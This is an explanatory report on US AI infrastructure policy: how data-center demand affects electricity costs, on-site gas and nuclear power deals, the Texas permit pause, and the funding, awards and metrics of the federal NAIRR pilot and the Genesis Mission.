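Defenders of data centers argue that large customers lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires and sells 10 TWh, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that buys another 2.5 TWh lowers this to 8 cents if the existing wires can serve it. If it needs upgrades that cost $400 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the fixed cost rises to 11.2 cents. In this example, households gain only if the upgrades cost less than $250 million a year or the data center pays for them itself.

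Some evidence supports the defenders' view. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew quickly from 2019 to 2024. But many of those states had spare capacity, which PJM lacks, so the argument is much weaker in PJM.

Technology companies have made voluntary pledges to pay for the power infrastructure their data centers need. In an August 2026 letter to Texas Governor Greg Abbott, OpenAI (2026) pledged that "project-driven infrastructure costs" would not fall on households or small businesses. The promise covers "OpenAI-developed projects", but other companies are developing most of the Stargate sites. It also leaves out the higher capacity prices that new demand causes across a region. In March 2026, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies had signed a broader pledge at the White House to pay for the new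 generation and grid upgrades their data centers need.

Contracts and regulated rates are easier to enforce. Under AEP Ohio's 2025 rules, new data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rules protect other customers from paying for idle lines but do not address capacity prices.

### Gas engines in Shackelford County

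Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. The largest Stargate example is in Shackelford County, Texas, where Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines of about 4.2 MW each, or 2,582 MW in total. The campus will need 1,400 MW for its computers and several hundred more for cooling. That leaves room for spare engines, which a site that does not rely on the grid needs because it has no other supply when engines fail.

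Until then, VoltaGrid had a permit for only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs, but Vantage was already constructing all ten data center buildings. Engines appeal to developers because the large, efficient turbines that utilities buy can take up to seven years to arrive.

On-site power hasn't always been faster. At Abilene, Crusoe got its permit for a 360 MW gas plant in six days and finished the first two buildings in a year. Later buildings fell behind, and the site lost power or cooling for days at a time in its first winter, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview. Amazon's grid-powered campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, before any Stargate site did. In New Mexico, Stargate's developers plan 2.45 GW of fuel cells, but the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the gas.

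Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data center without chips. His figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of about $26.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the total cost, including chips, because it would leave little for the chips.

Supplying the Shackelford campus with an average of 1.7 GW would emit about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming half a tonne per megawatt-hour, as well as nitrogen oxides. Texas regulators have let data centers start up hundreds of pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). Omaira Garcia, an Abilene resident who lives about 500 yards from the Stargate power plant,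 told the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight that nobody had mentioned the project until well after construction began.

### The Texas permit pause

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had courted data centers for years, but in August 2026 he paused approvals for new large ones to connect to the state's grid and ordered an audit of those waiting. President Trump, a fellow Republican, called this a "mistake" that he thought would have an economic cost. Abbott saw a risk to power and water supplies, and his press secretary replied that "unprecedented" growth in demand could endanger the grid, according to Webb (2026), in *Trump calls Texas’ data center crackdown a ‘mistake’*.

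A pause on grid connections does little to stop a campus that makes its own electricity. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data center projects, which held up VoltaGrid's application, but the agency's automated system kept approving some construction permits. After advocacy groups noticed, the agency suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications.

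Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer moratorium and predicted that he would end the pause after the vote. Permits had resumed by 16 November, before the grid operator published its audit, which it aims to release on 10 December. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott's office considered the information-gathering finished. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the agency had restarted permits without sharing the results, and called on the agency's commissioners to resign.

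Texas has issued data centers permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas generation, but only about 3 GW of that was operating or under construction in mid-November, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Thomas expects the state to permit another 4 to 8 GW by the time Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. Hinojosa says the new administration will not be able to stop data centers that already have permits.

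### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants run day and night, as data centers do, and emit no carbon dioxide while operating. Technology companies are paying to reopen closed plants, buying power from running ones and backing new small reactors. The table gives the dates the companies announced.

| Project | Buyer | Capacity (MW) | Announced date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan (restart) | Rural electric cooperatives | 800 | End of 2025 (missed) |
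| Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (restart) | Microsoft | 835 | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (restart) | Google | 615 | Early 2029 |
| Clinton, Illinois (running) | Meta | 1,121 | June 2027 |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (running) | Amazon | 1,920 | Full amount by 2032 |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee (new) | Google, through a public utility | 50 | 2030 |
| Cascade, Washington State (new) | Amazon | 320 at first | 2030s |

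Restarts are the quickest way to add nuclear power, but few closed plants are in good enough condition to reopen. The three restarts in the table total 2,250 MW, less than the gas engines planned for Shackelford County. Contracts with running plants add little or no electricity, so other customers may have to replace what the data centers buy. The plants' owners answer that long contracts keep reactors open. At Clinton, Meta's contract will replace a state subsidy that ends in 2027.

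New reactors have a poor record on time and cost. The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale, a small-reactor developer, and a group of Utah utilities canceled their project in 2023 after the expected price of its power rose by more than half. Supporters expect costs to fall once factories make the same small reactor many times, but no US company has done this yet.

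On 23 May 2025 Trump signed four orders meant to speed up nuclear construction. They set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 GW by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. They require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. They also let DOE authorize more test reactors itself, and DOE chose 11 test projects that August.

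In December 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review of a 345 MW reactor that TerraPower plans in Wyoming, about nine months ahead of schedule, and it approved construction the following March. About two thirds of the review took place before Trump signed his executive orders on nuclear licensing, so the orders can explain only part of the time saved. TerraPower still needs an operating license.

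Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argue that fixed deadlines and White House pressure weaken an independent safety regulator. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Supporters of the orders say the commission's reviews were too slow and costly for newer designs, which they consider safer. Many of those designs have little or no commercial operating history, so regulators have to rely more on tests and modeling to judge their safety.

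## Public computing for science, from the NAIRR pilot to the Genesis Mission

Companies are building the data centers described above for their own models and customers. Two federal programs try to give scientists access to similar tools. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the smaller one, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and DOE leads the Genesis Mission.

### The NAIRR pilot

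Training or closely studying a large AI model can take thousands of chips, and few universities own that many. NSF says many researchers and educators lack the tools they need "to investigate fundamental AI questions and train students". NAIRR gives them shared access to computers, data and models.

In 2020, Congress set up a task force to design NAIRR. In its final report in January 2023, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not fund the plan, so President Biden told NSF that October to start a pilot with whatever agencies and companies would contribute. NSF launched it in January 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, but the pilot continued.

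The companies involved include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. Researchers apply for computing rather than cash, such as time on a federal supercomputer or credits with a cloud company, and requests go through a monthly cycle, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

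The pilot had reached more than 400 research teams by autumn 2025. A year later, it had reached about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). These counts don't show how much computing each team received.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF expects the operations center to coordinate the partners, run a national portal and train users. But the award cannot pay for research or buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The computers still have to come from other federal programs and companies.

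The award averages $7 million a year. The task force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for a similar operating body, and most of the $2.6 billion it proposed was for computers and data. The agreement runs for five years, although Granted calls NAIRR "permanent". A law would make NAIRR more secure, and members of both parties introduced a bill to do this, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025.

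### What the Genesis Mission order requires

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order to speed up science with AI. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The program's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of US science and engineering within a decade, comes from a DOE press release quoted in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), not from the order. Meeting that goal would take growth of about 7% a year.

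Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order within DOE, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, directs the program.

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, which DOE has to build. The platform should bring together:

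- DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI agents that can plan and analyze experiments
- simulation and design software
- AI models trained for particular sciences
- federal, private and synthetic datasets
- robotic laboratories and manufacturing tools

In materials research, for example, a model might propose an alloy, an agent might simulate it, and a robotic laboratory might make and test a sample. Researchers could then use the result to improve the model.

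This approach suits some problems better than others, and Gil looks for those with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data. Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026) describes one candidate, a nuclear and particle physics model at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The researchers used 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's particle collider, and Gil said the results followed the pattern DOE wants.

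The order set six main deadlines for DOE.

| Deadline | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios at least 20 scientific challenges | 26 challenges published on 12 February |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing | Publication not required |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add more | Publication not required |
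| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories | Publication not required |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Video shown on 22 July |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president | Publication not required |

DOE published the challenges 20 days after the first deadline, but it may have sent them to Kratsios on time. In November 2026, Gil said that making existing datasets usable for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

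DOE demonstrated the Genesis Mission platform a month early, but with a pre-recorded video. It showed the video at a Washington summit after several delays, and some of the audience were disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Users sign in through their own institution, choose an AI model and receive an access key without going through procurement. They can then connect the model to simulation agents, laboratory data and their own tools.

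It is debatable whether the video met the 270-day deadline. The order asked DOE to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one of the challenges. FedScoop described how scientists would get access and link their tools, but did not describe a result on any particular challenge.

### The first year's awards

In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data, and $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to develop self-improving AI models for science. Zhang found that DOE had opened the competitions for some of these awards in 2024, before the Genesis Mission existed.

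DOE then offered $293 million for teams to work on the challenges and received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

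In October DOE added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million, and six smaller ones. DOE said this brought the total to 297 projects, or about one for every 17 proposals. FedScoop had put July's awards at $250 million, so the two rounds total about $409 million, well above the original offer. The July selections were not final, because DOE could still withdraw from negotiations with a team.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the October projects. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin" of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that lets operators test settings before using them on the real one. In another, a team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. RNA's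 shape affects what it does in a cell, and AI models trained on more known shapes should get better at predicting unknown ones. The team hopes this will help scientists engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

These projects are too new to have results, but the national laboratories have some. At Brookhaven, AI helped scientists find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare-earth element. This is an early step, but the Department of Energy says the approach could eventually replace more than 500 chemical steps with fewer than five.

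The October announcement uses "Super Intelligence" where DOE used to write "AI". In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to make the change, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name doesn't mean that DOE's systems are smarter than people.

### New supercomputers

Gil said in February that the laboratories did not have enough computing for the Genesis Mission, and called the gap between what scientists could use and what DOE had "massive". DOE plans three new AI supercomputers. It is partnering with the chipmaker AMD on Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne.

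The laboratories planned to deploy Lux and Equinox in 2026. Nvidia has announced 100,000 chips for Solstice, a quarter of the number planned for OpenAI's Abilene site.

Companies are paying for at least some of the hardware. When DOE announced Lux in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machine and the capital, DOE would host it, and they would share the computing power. DOE still needs money to run the computers and upgrade its buildings, and asked Congress for it in its 2027 budget request.

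Companies and nonprofits also contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which had about 70 members by November 2026. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members, including computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. Wilkinson reported that industry partners had committed $2.5 billion by November. Google's share in July was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. If companies value such gifts at the prices they charge customers, the gifts cost them less than the announced amounts.

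### How much of the money is new

Trump's Genesis Mission order came with no funding. An executive order can assign work to agencies, but only Congress can provide new money, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*.

In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, without a breakdown. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) collected some agencies' own figures. The Defense Department expected to commit $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from 2027. DOE provided $250 million, and NASA estimated $100 million over several years. These figures add up to about $1.85 billion, leaving more than $3 billion of the announced total unexplained.

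None of the $1.85 billion is clearly new money. DOE's share came out of its existing budget, and most of the Defense Department's share depends on a 2027 budget that Congress had not yet passed. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a wider push to redirect federal science funding.

The clearest case of additional money comes from a budget law passed in July 2025, four months before the order. It gave DOE $150 million for AI in science and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million. The money paid for some of the December awards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, traces most of the rest of DOE's Genesis funding to its regular appropriations and to research funds that the laboratories control.

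For 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut the budget of DOE's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's basic physical science, by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion. Biological and environmental research would take the deepest cut, 54%. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support the three supercomputers and coordinate DOE's Genesis work. That money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects under Biden, not from the Office of Science cut, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026).

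Congress has resisted both ideas. The House spending bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by $275 million, to $8.53 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. In November Senate appropriators proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported. Congress has not settled on a final figure, and DOE is operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the program is "limited by funding" and needs Congress's support to reach full scale.

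### The "Genesis tax"

At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright denied that Genesis takes money from the Office of Science's research programs, saying its AI tools apply to every scientific field (Zhang, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*, 2026). Gil has also rejected reports that DOE is diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

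Wright's answer about who benefits from the tools does not address Foster's complaint about who pays for them. IFP's account of the funding supports Foster, since money spent from a regular research budget is no longer available for the other work it would have funded. Almeida (2026), writing for Granted, says nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly steady. The size of the cut is uncertain because Granted is a commercial grants site and Gil disputes this kind of report.

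But much of the money still goes to scientists. Universities and national laboratories lead 255 of the 278 projects chosen in July. Researchers whose work fits one of the challenges may get more money than before, while those in other areas could get less.

### Too many goals, and no agreed way to measure them

IFP supports the Genesis Mission but thinks 26 challenges are too many, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal. The challenges range from fusion energy and water forecasting to housing costs and digitizing old nuclear records, and DOE is also trying to build a platform for all of science. IFP wants DOE to decide whether the platform or the challenges matter more, and to concentrate on a few results the public would notice.

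DOE has instead lengthened its list, which had grown to 33 by July as other agencies joined, FedScoop reported. IFP acknowledges a political reason for a long list. Each national laboratory has its own specialties and supporters in Congress, and a shorter list would leave some of them out. A long list may be easier to get through Congress, but it spreads a limited budget more thinly.

The number of challenges would matter less if DOE had a clear test of success. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked how DOE would measure doubled productivity, Wright suggested measuring how fast scientists discover drugs, or checking whether $1 trillion of yearly spending could yield as much progress as $2 trillion would otherwise buy. The second idea only restates the goal, because there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on research progress. The speed of drug discovery is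 easier to measure, but it covers only a small part of science.

The metrics Gil proposed to Congress in December 2025 were computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and how many scientists adopt them. Most of these describe what goes into research. DOE could do well on all four without producing more discoveries. Counting papers would not help much either, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new.

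Some goals are specific enough to check. DOE's nuclear energy challenge aims to deliver reactors in half the time and cut operating costs by more than half. Gil has set dates for error-free quantum computers (2028) and commercially viable fusion plants (the 2030s), according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But meeting those goals would not prove that the Genesis Mission was responsible, because private companies are working on the same problems and buying their own AI tools.

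DOE could run a better test using the proposals, more than 4,700 of which it turned down. By tracking the teams that narrowly missed selection and those that narrowly made it, DOE could estimate how much its money and platform add beyond the AI tools that any laboratory can already buy.
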